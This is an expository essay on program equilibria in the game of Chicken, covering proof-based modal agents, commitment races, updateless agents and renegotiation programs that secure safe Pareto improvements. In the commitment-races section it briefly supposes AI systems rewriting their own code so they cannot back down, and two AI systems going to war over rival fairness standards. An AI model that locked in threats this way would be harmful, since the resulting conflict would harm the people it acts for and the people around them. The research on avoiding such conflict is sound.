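| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Player 1 dares** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

If we count swerving as cooperating and daring as defecting, these payoffs are ordered almost as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In both games, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and second best when both cooperate. Only the two lowest payoffs are swapped. In Chicken, mutual defection (the crash) is worse than cooperating with a defector, so the best response to a darer is to swerve.

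The base game therefore has two Nash equilibria without randomising, in which one player dares and the other swerves. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either player would gain 2 by daring. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player dares with probability 1/6. If the other player dares with probability q, swerving earns 3 − 2q on average and daring earns 5 − 14q, and these are equal at q = 1/6. On average, each player then earns about 2.67 and the two crash once in 36 games.

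The same two formulas give the minimax payoff. Both fall as q rises, so an opponent does the most damage by always daring. The other player then gets 1 for swerving or −9 for daring, so the minimax payoff is 1.

Each of the three outcomes without a crash gives the players 6 in total, so an outcome is efficient exactly when the players never crash. They can divide the 6 in any way that leaves each at least 1, even without shared randomness. If player 2 always swerves and player 1 dares with probability r, the payoffs are 3 + 2r and 3 − 2r. Swapping the roles gives the divisions that favor player 2. By Tennenholtz's folk theorem, a program equilibrium can achieve each of these divisions when the players submit their programs at the same time.

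Both players can reach (3, 3) by submitting a CliqueBot that dares against any program other than its own copy. A player who submits anything else earns at most 1. For (5, 1), the programs don't need to read each other's code. Player 1 submits DareBot, which always dares, and player 2 submits SwerveBot, which always swerves. Player 2 can't do better, because the only other possible result against DareBot is a crash. The outcome (1, 5) works the same way with the players exchanged.

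All the efficient outcomes are attainable, but so far (3, 3) requires the two programs to have identical text. Two programmers who word the rule differently would collide and get −9 each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same mistake would give them the payoff for mutual defection. It therefore matters more in Chicken that programs can recognise each other's behaviour even when their text differs.

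### Four rules for acting on a proof

A simple proof-based program looks for a proof that the other program will take a certain action, and has one response if it finds the proof and another if it doesn't. With two actions, this allows four rules:

- FairBot swerves if it proves that the other program swerves. Otherwise it dares.
- CupodBot dares if it proves that the other program dares. Otherwise it swerves.
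- Program A dares if it proves that the other program swerves. Otherwise it swerves.
- Program B swerves if it proves that the other program dares. Otherwise it dares.

FairBot and CupodBot copy the action they prove. A and B do the opposite, which is the best response in Chicken. Writing S for swerve and D for dare, their definitions are

A(X) = S ↔ ¬□[X(A) = S],

B(X) = S ↔ □[X(B) = D].

None of these rules refers to payoffs, so the results that Duclaux and colleagues checked for the Prisoner's Dilemma also hold in Chicken. Two FairBots both swerve, and two CupodBots crash. When FairBot plays CupodBot, FairBot dares and CupodBot swerves.

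We can work out the matches of A and B with the chain of worlds from the previous section. This works because each program's action eventually stops changing as we move up the chain. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (Mennen, 2017), which extends modal agents to arbitrary games, explains why. A statement of the form □φ can change only once, from true to false, because it is false in every world above one where φ fails. A modal agent's action depends on finitely many such statements, so it can change only finitely often.

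Each cell below gives the action of the first program and then that of the second.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot and FairBot** | S, S | S, S | S, S | S, S |
| **A and A** | D, D | S, S | S, S | S, S |
| **B and B** | S, S | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **FairBot and A** | S, D | D, D | D, S | D, S |
| **A and B** | D, S | D, S | D, S | D, S |
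| **FairBot and B** | S, S | S, D | D, D | D, D |
| **FairBot and DareBot** | S, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **A and DareBot** | D, D | S, D | S, D | S, D |
| **B and DareBot** | S, D | S, D | S, D | S, D |

Two copies of A both swerve. If one copy found a proof that the other swerves, it would dare, and the other copy, which runs the same search, would dare too. The proved statement would then be false. Assuming that Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, no such proof exists, so both copies default to swerving. By the same argument, two copies of B both dare and crash. A proof that the other copy dares would make both swerve, so neither copy finds one.

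When A meets B, A looks for a proof that B swerves, and B looks for a proof that A dares. If A finds its proof, it dares, and if B finds its proof, it swerves, so each would make true the statement the other is trying to prove. As with two FairBots, Löb's theorem implies that both programs find their proofs.

FairBot beats A because A dares whenever it can prove that its opponent swerves. If Peano Arithmetic proved that A swerves, it could also prove that FairBot swerves in return, and A would find that proof and dare. This would make the first proof's conclusion false, so no such proof exists and FairBot dares. A cannot prove the false statement that FairBot swerves, so A swerves.

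FairBot also dares against B, because FairBot swerves only if it can prove that B swerves, and B swerves only if it can prove that FairBot dares. B should swerve here, but it can't prove that FairBot dares. FairBot dares only because its proof search fails, and Peano Arithmetic can't prove that such a search fails without assuming its own consistency. B therefore dares too, and they crash.

Some of these entries can be checked with the symmetry that Duclaux and colleagues used for DupocBot and CupodBot. Swapping "swerve" and "dare" in A's rule gives B's rule. Two copies of B must therefore do the opposite of what two copies of A do, and A and B must take opposite actions when they play each other. The table's entries meet both conditions.

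Limits on proof length don't change most of these results, but they could change FairBot's matches with A and B. In each match, one program's action depends on its own search failing and, as with PrudentBot, the proof of that failure may be too long for the other program to find. If FairBot could prove within its limit that A's search fails, it could prove that A swerves, and both would swerve. If B could prove within its limit that FairBot's search fails, it would swerve and avoid the crash.

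### Which pairs are in equilibrium

The payoffs below follow from the settled actions, with the row player's payoff first. Against SwerveBot, FairBot swerves, while A and B both dare.

| | FairBot | A | B | DareBot | SwerveBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 5, 1 | −9, −9 | −9, −9 | 3, 3 |
| **A** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 5, 1 |
| **B** | −9, −9 | 1, 5 | −9, −9 | 1, 5 | 5, 1 |
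| **DareBot** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **SwerveBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Two FairBots form a program equilibrium against all deviations, including programs that are not in the table. FairBot swerves only when the other program swerves, which gives the other player 3. Otherwise FairBot dares, and the other player gets at most 1.

Two copies of A also earn 3 each, but they are not in equilibrium, because either player could earn 5 by switching to DareBot, against which A swerves. Switching to FairBot would also earn 5.

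DareBot and A are in equilibrium at (5, 1). DareBot's player gets the highest payoff in the game, and A's player can't do better than 1 against a program that always dares. DareBot is in equilibrium with B and SwerveBot for the same reasons. FairBot and A also produce (5, 1), but they are not in equilibrium, because A's player could switch to FairBot and get 3.

B follows the same recipe as FairBot with a different target, even though it crashes with its own copy. The recipe is to choose a target outcome, play your part in it if you can prove that the other program plays its part, and otherwise punish. If the target is (5, 1), player 2's part is to swerve when player 1 dares, and the punishment is to dare, which is B's rule. Player 1's part and punishment are both to dare, so the recipe gives player 1 DareBot. B crashes with FairBot because FairBot's target is (3, 3), and each program punishes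 the other for not playing its part in the punisher's target. Barasz and colleagues list this conflict between targets as an open problem. They note that natural analogues of FairBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game between programs, but they don't indicate how to settle it.

In Chicken, (3, 3) is the obvious outcome to aim for, because it is the only efficient outcome without randomising that treats the players alike. A programmer who wants equal treatment will probably write something like FairBot. A programmer who expects the other side to give way will write DareBot, and if both programmers expect this, their bots collide.

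### CarefulBot and AstuteBot

*Modal Chicken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to design better modal agents for this game. Its author wanted a program that swerves against its own copy but otherwise swerves only if the opponent doesn't. The author describes the post as a first attempt at the technical details and ends by saying that all of it may be nonsense.

The first design, CarefulBot, was meant to express the rule "I swerve if and only if my opponent doesn't swerve". No program can follow this rule against its own copy, because both copies act alike. A modal agent also can't react directly to what its opponent does, only to what it can prove. As defined, CarefulBot swerves if it proves that the opponent dares, which makes it program B.

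Two copies of CarefulBot crash when they play each other, as the chain of worlds shows. *Modal Chicken* argues that they swerve, but it infers "CarefulBot provably swerves" from "CarefulBot swerves", which doesn't follow, as readers pointed out in the comments. The post's other two results for CarefulBot are correct. It dares against a program that always swerves, and swerves against one that always dares.

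One commenter proposed the name CarefulBot for program A, which swerves unless it can prove that the opponent swerves. Another asked what happens when two such programs use proof systems of different strength, and argued, with some doubt about the proof, that the program with the stronger system wins. The chain of worlds confirms this for a copy of A that uses Peano Arithmetic against one that uses PA+1, which is Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. A statement is provable in PA+1 at a given world if it holds in all lower worlds except world 0, which the extra axiom rules out.

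| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A with PA+1** | D | D | D |
| **A with Peano Arithmetic** | D | S | S |

The weaker program swerves from world 1 on, and the stronger one can prove this because it may ignore world 0. With B the actions are swapped, so the stronger program proves that the weaker one dares, and therefore swerves. A better proof system thus helps a player who submits A and hurts one who submits B, although in B's case it does prevent the crash. Players who both use A would have a reason to keep adding axioms, but this would not help them against DareBot, which beats every version of A without proving anything.

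The post's second design, AstuteBot, dares, roughly, if it can prove that daring would lead its opponent to prove that AstuteBot dares and swerve in response. According to the post, AstuteBot swerves against its own copy and against DareBot, dares against SwerveBot and CarefulBot, and makes CarefulBot swerve. A commenter objected that the verbal and formal parts of the definition don't match, so it is unclear whether AstuteBot does any of this. Program A does all of it with a much simpler rule, as the payoff table shows. But A has no way to discourage an opponent from submitting DareBot, and neither would AstuteBot if it worked as described.

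### Copying a simulated action

In Chicken, the ε-grounded FairBot swerves with probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. Two copies therefore always swerve and earn 3 each. Because this program does not refer to payoffs either, Oesterheld's result that it is compatible with the proof-based FairBot carries over from the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The ε-grounded FairBot even achieves mutual swerving with program A, which the proof-based FairBot does not. A cannot prove that the ε-grounded FairBot is certain to swerve. If it could, A would dare, and the ε-grounded FairBot would usually copy that, so it would not be certain to swerve. A therefore swerves, the ε-grounded FairBot does too, and both players get 3.

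Against DareBot, the ε-grounded FairBot dares with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, DareBot earns −7.6 on average and the ε-grounded FairBot earns −8. A player facing the ε-grounded FairBot therefore has good reason not to dare every time, but this does not rule out daring occasionally.

Suppose a player submits a program that dares with a small probability p. The ε-grounded FairBot copies a separate run of this program, with fresh random numbers, so it dares with probability (1 − ε)p, independently of what the player's program actually does. Compared with 3, the player gains 2 when daring alone, loses 2 when only the other program dares, and loses 12 in a crash. The average payoff is

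3 + 2p[1 − (1 − ε)p] − 2(1 − p)(1 − ε)p − 12(1 − ε)p² = 3 + 2εp − 12(1 − ε)p².

For small enough p, this is more than 3. The best choice is p = ε/(12(1 − ε)), which gains ε²/(12(1 − ε)). Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore not quite in equilibrium for any ε between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, however, the player does best by daring a little less than 1% of the time, which gains less than 0.001.

The problem arises because the gain from daring and the loss from being dared are both exactly 2 in this matrix, and the other program copies daring only with probability 1 − ε, so each extra bit of daring provokes slightly less in return. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains 1 and provokes a loss of 3, so the loss still outweighs the gain when the copying is slightly imperfect. The same would be true in Chicken with slightly different payoffs. If the payoff for swerving against a darer were 0.5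 instead of 1, two ε-grounded FairBots would be in exact equilibrium for any ε up to 0.2.

An exact equilibrium also exists for the original payoffs if the programs share random numbers. Cooper and colleagues design programs that act as if they were in a repeated game. Each program counts the numbers in the shared stream before the first one below ε and treats that count as the number of earlier rounds. It then simulates both programs in all of those rounds, giving them the same stream with some of the first numbers removed, and chooses its action based on the whole history.

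In Chicken, such a program can swerve as long as the other program has swerved in every earlier round, and dare from then on if it hasn't. It should also treat any use of private random numbers as a breach, which rules out daring 1% of the time. If a program first dares in some round, that round is the real one with probability ε, and its player gains 2. With probability 1 − ε the real round comes later, when the other program dares and the player gets at most 1 instead of 3. Daring therefore brings no net gain if ε is at most ½.

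A program that gives the best response to a simulation of its opponent, where A uses proofs, does badly against a copy of itself. Suppose a program swerves immediately with probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and does the opposite of what it sees. When two copies play, the chain of simulations alternates between swerving and daring, and each copy dares with probability (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), or about 47% if ε is 0.1. Their choices are independent, so they crash in about 22% of games and earn only 0.31 each on average, compared with 2.67 in the mixed equilibrium of the base game, where nobody reads any code. The program also always swerves against DareBot, so it can be exploited in the same way as A.

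### Punishing a darer or giving way

Every program that swerves against DareBot has this problem. If player 1 submits such a program, player 2 can earn 5, the highest payoff in the game, by submitting DareBot. Player 2 must therefore earn 5 in any program equilibrium that includes player 1's program, which leaves player 1 with 1.

To get more than 1 in equilibrium, a player needs a program that dares against DareBot at least some of the time. But the best response to DareBot is always to swerve, which earns 1, while daring causes a crash and earns −9. A program in Chicken therefore can't punish a darer and respond best to it at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, a single action does both.

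Choosing programs at random doesn't avoid the dilemma either. Mennen considers a game in which two players each want a fair chance of exploiting the other. Each player picks one of two modal agents at random, and the combination determines who exploits whom, as a shared coin flip would. In Chicken, these programs would give each player an even chance of getting 5 or 1. But both of player 1's programs cooperate with a constant defector, so player 2 can submit DareBot and get 5 every time.

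FairBot never cooperates with a defector, which helps its player in the Prisoner's Dilemma but can hurt them in Chicken. If the other player submits DareBot with probability q and FairBot otherwise, FairBot's average payoff is 3 − 12q. SwerveBot's is 3 − 2q, because it gets 3 against FairBot and 1 against DareBot. SwerveBot therefore does better whenever q is above zero. Each player would like the other to believe that daring will be punished, but would prefer not to carry out the punishment. If both players reason this way and submit SwerveBot, each could again do better by switching to DareBot.

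PrudentBot is a partial remedy because it also checks how the other program treats DareBot. It dares against SwerveBot, which does not punish darers, so SwerveBot's player gets only 1. Two PrudentBots are in equilibrium at (3, 3), and so are PrudentBot and FairBot. If the other player submits DareBot with probability q and PrudentBot otherwise, SwerveBot always gets 1, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 3 − 12q. Submitting a program that punishes darers is therefore better than submitting SwerveBot when q is below 1/6.

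This remedy assumes no limit on the length of the programs' proofs. With a limit, two PrudentBots might both dare, depending on the answer to the unsolved question about proof length. That failure would lower each player's payoff by 12 in Chicken, compared with 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs that Duclaux and colleagues use.

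## Committing first and resisting commitments

So far, the players have submitted their programs simultaneously, without seeing each other's. Now suppose player 1 submits first, and player 2 reads that program before writing one. In Chicken, player 1 can submit DareBot, and player 2's best response is to swerve, which gives player 1 the full payoff of 5.

### Why it helps to commit first

Player 1 gains here by giving up an option. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses after seeing it. Thomas Schelling applied the idea to threats and bargaining in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. For example, a driver in Chicken can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. This works only if the other driver sees it and knows the wheel can't be replaced.

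A submitted program meets both conditions, because its author can no longer change it and the other player can read it. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) study such commitments in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* Their main application is smart contracts, public programs on a blockchain that run without their creators' control. In one example, player 2 has a coin and chooses whether to give it to player 1, who can then start a nuclear war. Ordinarily player 2 keeps the coin, because player 1 would gain nothing by starting the war. But if player 1 first submits a program that starts the war unless it receives the coin, player 2 hands it over.

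The first program can also make threats that depend on what later programs contain. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the letters in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. Retaliating would be pointless by then, but the prospect of it deters an attack. An enemy that can read the letter could order its own submarines, before the letter is written, to strike if it calls for retaliation. The prime minister must then either provoke an attack or leave the country without a deterrent.

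Conditional threats of this kind make going first valuable even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where committing to defect gains nothing against FairBot. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Player 1 can first submit a program that cooperates with probability 0.4 if it can prove that player 2's program always cooperates, and otherwise defects. Player 2 then gets an average of 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 by always cooperating and at most 0 by doing anything else. Player 2 therefore cooperates, and player 1 averages 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation.

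In the Stag Hunt, moving first gives a player no advantage over the other, since both want the same outcome. An early commitment can even help everyone when the players mainly need to coordinate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the example of a large firm that commits to a technical standard and so changes what others expect.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can commit in advance, in any order. Chicken is not resilient because whoever commits first gets 5. They also compared two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In one, the seller can submit a program that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that arrived, and lose a deposit as a result. The other scheme is resilient.

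### Commitment races

If committing first is an advantage, both players have reason to hurry. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. They don't care, for instance, whether past bullying created the choice they face. Such an agent makes threats when it expects others to give in, and gives in to credible threats itself. It may resist a threat to avoid a reputation for giving in, which would invite more threats, but if the stakes are high enough it still gives in. Each agent therefore gains by committing before it learns of the other's commitment.

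An agent can learn about another's commitments by thinking as well as by looking. Kokotajlo therefore says that whether an agent commits "first" depends on how much it has already worked out about the other, not on clock time. This gives each agent a reason to commit before thinking much, though both would be better off if they learned more before committing. If both commit without knowing of the other's commitment, their commitments may be incompatible, as when both drivers in Chicken throw out their steering wheels.

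This can happen even when both agents want to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely. When they meet years later, they go to war because one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

These standards can clash. Suppose the two agents can share 10 units, but the second can use at most 6, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 10 for the first and 6 for the second, so they receive 6.25 and 3.75. If the first agent insists on 6.25 and the second on 5, their demands add up to 11.25, and each regards the other as a bully.

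One objection is that a capable agent would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may make agents act before they are wise enough to see it. Another objection is that people seldom end up in such fights. But an AI could make itself unable to back down by altering its own code, and might find it easier than a person to convince others that it had done so. Kokotajlo is not certain the problem is big, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

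### Why a player might refuse to look

DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, explains why players might not read the other's program first even when they can. Suppose Bob can look at Alice's program on a trusted server before he submits his own. Looking would help him avoid a clash. But Alice's program may demand more if he has looked, because someone who looks first is probably planning to adapt. Bob could instead submit a program without looking and have it lower its demands whenever they clash with Alice's. Alice's program can check for that feature too, and demand more if it finds it. (Programs that renegotiate after a clash avoid this weakness, as the next section explains.)

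The Chicken payoffs show when Bob would risk not looking. If he looks and Alice's program responds by daring, he swerves and gets 1. If he submits DareBot without looking, and Alice's program dares with probability p, his average payoff is 5 − 14p, as in the base game, which is more than 1 when p is below 2/7. Now suppose each player thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will swerve. Each correctly calculates from that belief that DareBot will get 2.2 on average, so both submit it, and both get −9 because their beliefs about each other were wrong.

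### Refusing some of the time

A player who always gives way invites demands, but refusing every demand leads to conflict with anyone who has already committed. A proposed compromise is to give way most of the time but refuse just often enough that the other player doesn't gain by making the demand.

In Chicken, suppose player 2's program swerves if player 1's program does, but dares with probability q against DareBot. By the same formula, DareBot then earns 5 − 14q. Player 1 can earn 3 by submitting a program that swerves, so player 1 gains nothing by submitting DareBot instead if q is at least 1/7. At exactly 1/7 player 1 is indifferent, so player 2 would want q to be slightly higher.

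Against DareBot, player 2 now crashes with probability q and averages 1 − 10q, which is about −0.43 at q = 1/7. Always swerving would have given 1, so refusing lowers player 2's average by about 1.43. FairBot, which always dares against DareBot, loses 10 compared with swerving. If crashes are worse, player 2 can refuse less often, but each refusal does more harm. For example, if a crash gave each player −95, refusing 2% of the time would be enough, and it would lower player 2's average against DareBot by 1.92.

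Player 1 might try to get around this by daring only some of the time. If player 1's program dares with probability d, player 2's program must dare with probability at least d/(1 + 6d) to keep player 1's average payoff at 3 or below. That minimum is 1/8 when d is 1/2, and it is close to d when d is small.

Whether player 2 gains by refusing to give way to DareBot depends on which opponents it expects to meet. Some opponents read player 2's program first and submit DareBot only if doing so benefits them. Against these readers, occasional refusal raises player 2's payoff from 1 to 3. Others have already committed to DareBot without looking, and against these blind committers, occasional refusal lowers player 2's payoff by 10/7. Occasional refusal is therefore better on average than always giving way if there are more than 5/7 as many readers as blind committers. FairBot is better than always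 giving way only if there are more than five times as many.

Occasional refusal is also a commitment, because it helps player 2 only if the other player foresees it and takes it into account.

### When both sides resist

These calculations assumed that both players consider 3 each to be fair. If they disagree about what is fair, each may think the other's demand is unfair. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses two agents who play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which they get 12 each by always cooperating and 8 each by always defecting. The first agent considers (12, 12) fair, while the second thinks it should be (11, 13). If neither gives way, they both get 8. But if the first agent accepts (11, 13), other agents have a reason to claim a skewed idea of fairness too.

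Yudkowsky suggests a bargain such as (10, 11). The second agent gets less than the 12 it would get under the first agent's standard, so it gains nothing by insisting on 13. The first agent gets less than the 11 that the second was willing to grant it. Both still get more than 8. The rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. *Cooperative Oracles* develops this into a formal model in which each player has a set of outcomes that it regards as fair.

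A reader of Yudkowsky's post proposed (11, 12) instead, which gives each agent exactly what the other thinks it deserves and is better for both than (10, 11). Other readers objected that an agent's claim would then affect only the other agent's payoff, so it could exaggerate, or threaten to, without losing anything. The extra loss in Yudkowsky's version gives both agents a reason not to.

The same idea works in Chicken. Suppose player 1 considers (4, 2) fair and player 2 considers (3, 3) fair. If each gets what the other thinks fair, the result is (3, 2), a total of 5 instead of 6. A crash gives the players −18 in total, so programs with shared randomness can reach this result by crashing in one game out of 24. If each player instead claimed the full 5, each would get 1, and they would crash in one game out of six. A small disagreement about fairness thus does little damage. The players no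 longer have to agree on what is fair, but their programs need compatible ways of handling the disagreement.

### Updateless agents

Some researchers hope that agents could avoid commitment races by being updateless. An updateless agent works out which policy looks best given the beliefs it starts with (its prior), and follows that policy whatever it learns later. An ordinary agent instead revises its beliefs when it learns something and then does what now looks best.

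In a standard example, someone asks the agent for $100 if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the same person gives the agent $1,000, but only if they predict that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has already seen heads gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, the policy of paying was worth (1,000 − 100)/2 = $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

In Chicken, an updateless agent doesn't have to swerve just because it learns that the other player has committed to daring. If its policy is to dare slightly more than one time in seven against such an opponent, it does so no matter who committed first. An opponent who knows this gains nothing by rushing to commit. Defenders of updatelessness therefore argue that commitment races only happen between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. They also point out that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid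 information, because its policy can specify in advance how to respond to anything it might learn, including by ignoring it.

Critics answer that how well the policy works depends on the agent's prior. An updateless agent that starts out believing that others usually give way may choose a policy of always daring. If its opponent starts with the same belief, they crash. The agent could learn more before choosing a policy, but then what it learns about its opponent may influence its choice, and the opponent can exploit this. It also cannot learn everything first and then decide what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

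The critics argue that an updateless agent still has to choose whether to punish an agent that dares or give way to it, and agents with different priors may choose differently. Refusing occasionally doesn't solve this problem, because it relies on the other side responding to the incentive. The other side could likewise expect its opponents to respond to incentives, and punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own.

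Another defence is that sufficiently capable agents will reason alike and so choose compatible policies. DiGiovanni objects that agents can share a decision theory and still differ in what evidence they notice and how they model the situation. Greater ability might not help either, since the opponent may be more able too. For example, a Go player who improves finds it easier to beat a given opponent, but no easier to beat a copy of themselves.

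*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is more optimistic about superintelligent AI. It accepts that committing before reading others' commitments protects an agent from threats but risks a race. But it argues that agents too rigid to negotiate have no power in deals between agents that only reason about each other, because such agents are either stupid or made by more intelligent beings, and others would deal with those beings instead. This argument is less reassuring in a program game, where a DareBot can cause a crash without being intelligent and its author can't change it after submitting it. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but finds several common arguments for this unconvincing.

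### The boomerang protocol

Another approach changes how commitments become binding. The boomerang protocol uses a shared registry, such as a blockchain, that records when each player publishes a commitment. The commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, each player sends the registry a single sealed decision to keep or withdraw their commitment, and reveals it afterwards. A player's decision may depend on the other player's decision only if the other's commitment becomes binding first.

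Suppose Alice publishes a commitment to dare, and a second later Bob publishes the same commitment before seeing hers. They would crash without the protocol, but it lets Bob send the decision "withdraw if Alice keeps hers, otherwise keep mine". No other decision is ever better for him with the Chicken payoffs, because he gets 1 instead of −9 if Alice keeps her commitment, and 5 if she withdraws and swerves. Alice can work this out, so she keeps her commitment and gets 5.

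Another rule allows bargaining after the race. Alice may agree to let her decision depend on a later offer from Bob, which helps if the hasty result was inefficient. For instance, if swerving would wreck Bob's car, he could pay Alice a little so that they both stop.

The protocol relies on both players accepting that Alice came first. If the registry records the same time for both commitments, neither player can use a conditional decision, and they are back in ordinary Chicken. If there are two registries and each player came first on one of them, both may keep their commitments and crash. Coming first is worth 4 more than coming second, so the players will still race to publish, though losing the race no longer means crashing. If they are equally likely to win, each averages 3, the same as if both always swerved. But a player with a faster connection may get 5 every time.

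Players can also get around the order by committing elsewhere. If Bob destroys his ability to swerve before the game starts, the registry's record makes no difference. The sealed decisions are also hard to combine with readable code. Suppose Bob's program always keeps its commitment to dare. If Alice's program can read this, its best response is to withdraw and swerve, even though Alice came first. The protocol tries to prevent such early disclosure by letting anyone who learns a sealed decision too soon cancel the commitment, but here Alice has learned it from the source code before Bob's program has sent anything. A registry also cannot order the commitments that Kokotajlo describes, which agents make while reasoning about each other, before either has published anything.

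## Bargaining when several outcomes are efficient

The proposals so far are meant to keep players from making incompatible demands. In another approach, players still sometimes misjudge each other, but their programs limit the damage before anyone acts. The players don't have to agree on what is fair, but the share each is guaranteed is much smaller than a fair one.

### How programs that read each other can still clash

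*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates the problem with the Scheduling Game. Two people each let an AI assistant arrange a meeting for them. Each assistant chooses one of three time slots, and the meeting takes place only if both choose the same one.

| | Player 2 chooses slot 1 | Player 2 chooses slot 2 | Player 2 chooses slot 3 |
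|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Slots 1 and 2 have the same payoffs as the two technical standards in the earlier example. Slot 3 is a compromise that favours neither player. It is better than missing the meeting, but it is inefficient because slot 1 would give player 1 more and player 2 just as much.

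Player 2 might submit this "flexible program": "If the other program's text is 'always slot 1', choose slot 1. Otherwise choose slot 2." This makes sense for player 2, who gets 3 if player 1 gives way and still meets player 1 if not.

Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 submits the flexible program with probability q, and "always slot 2" otherwise. If player 1 submits "always slot 1", it earns 3 against the flexible program and 0 against "always slot 2", for an average of 3q. With any other program, player 1 earns at most 1, because both of player 2's programs then choose slot 2. Player 1 therefore does best with "always slot 1" if q is more than 1/3. If player 2 has the corresponding belief about player 1, it submits "always slot 2". The programs then choose different slots and both players get 0, even though either program could have read the other.

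DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium, which consists of a pair of programs and a belief for each player about what the other will submit. Each program must maximize its owner's expected payoff given that owner's belief, but the belief can be wrong. This is not a program equilibrium, since either player would gain by giving way. For strangers who submit one program each, subjective equilibrium is a better description than program equilibrium, because they have had no chance to learn what the other will do.

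Players in a subjective equilibrium may believe almost anything, so we learn little from showing that some outcome can occur in one. A useful result has to hold for a wide range of beliefs.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the players play that leaves each of them at least as well off, however they would have played without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea for players who have representatives play for them and can't assign probabilities to what the representatives will do. For example, two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning it as a war would. Each side's expected share of the territory stays the same, and both avoid the damage of fighting.

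In a program game, the change replaces p₁ with a new program f₁(p₁), and p₂ with f₂(p₂). It is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every pair of original programs and for both players i,

Uᵢ(f₁(p₁), f₂(p₂)) ≥ Uᵢ(p₁, p₂),

and at least one player gains for at least one pair.

DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements from renegotiation programs. Each one combines a default program, which can be whatever the player would have submitted anyway, with a renegotiation function, which maps each outcome of the base game to an outcome that is at least as good for both players.

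1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default program against it and play the result.
2. If it is, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome.
4. If both functions give the same new outcome, play your part in it.
5. If they don't, play what your default program chose in step 2.

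The program doesn't need a separate test for inefficiency. If the defaults reach an efficient outcome, no other outcome is better for one player and as good for the other, so the payoffs stay the same.

Suppose the defaults are "always slot 1" and "always slot 2", and both renegotiation functions replace any mismatch with both players choosing slot 3. Since the defaults don't match and both functions return slot 3, the programs choose it. Each player gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0. If player 2's default had been the flexible program, both defaults would have chosen slot 1, and player 1 would still have got a payoff of 3.

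The new outcome can still be bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two agents negotiating over the values of a future AI. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. If their programs renegotiate only the use of the device, it doesn't go off, but the two agents still fight for control.

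### Why a player would agree to renegotiate

A safe Pareto improvement helps both players if both adopt it, but each player decides independently whether to do so. A player might fear that being willing to renegotiate would look like weakness.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under one main assumption, a player never expects to do worse by turning a program into a renegotiation program with the original as its default. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or if the two renegotiation functions return different outcomes, both players play as they would have without renegotiation. If the functions return the same outcome, both players do at least as well as before. A player who prefers to renegotiate when it makes no difference will therefore always do so.

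The first two cases depend on the assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation. This means that when two programs don't end up renegotiating with each other, each must treat the other exactly as it would treat the other's default. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that anyone would treat a renegotiation program worse than its default when both behave the same way towards them.

Taken literally, though, the flexible program breaks this rule. It chooses slot 1 only if the other program's text is exactly "always slot 1". A renegotiation program with that default has a different text, so the flexible program would choose slot 2 against it. Player 1 would then get 0 instead of 3, and player 2 would get 0 instead of 1, which gives player 2 a reason to write the program more carefully. But the assumption still rules out some of the simplest programs that react to another program's text.

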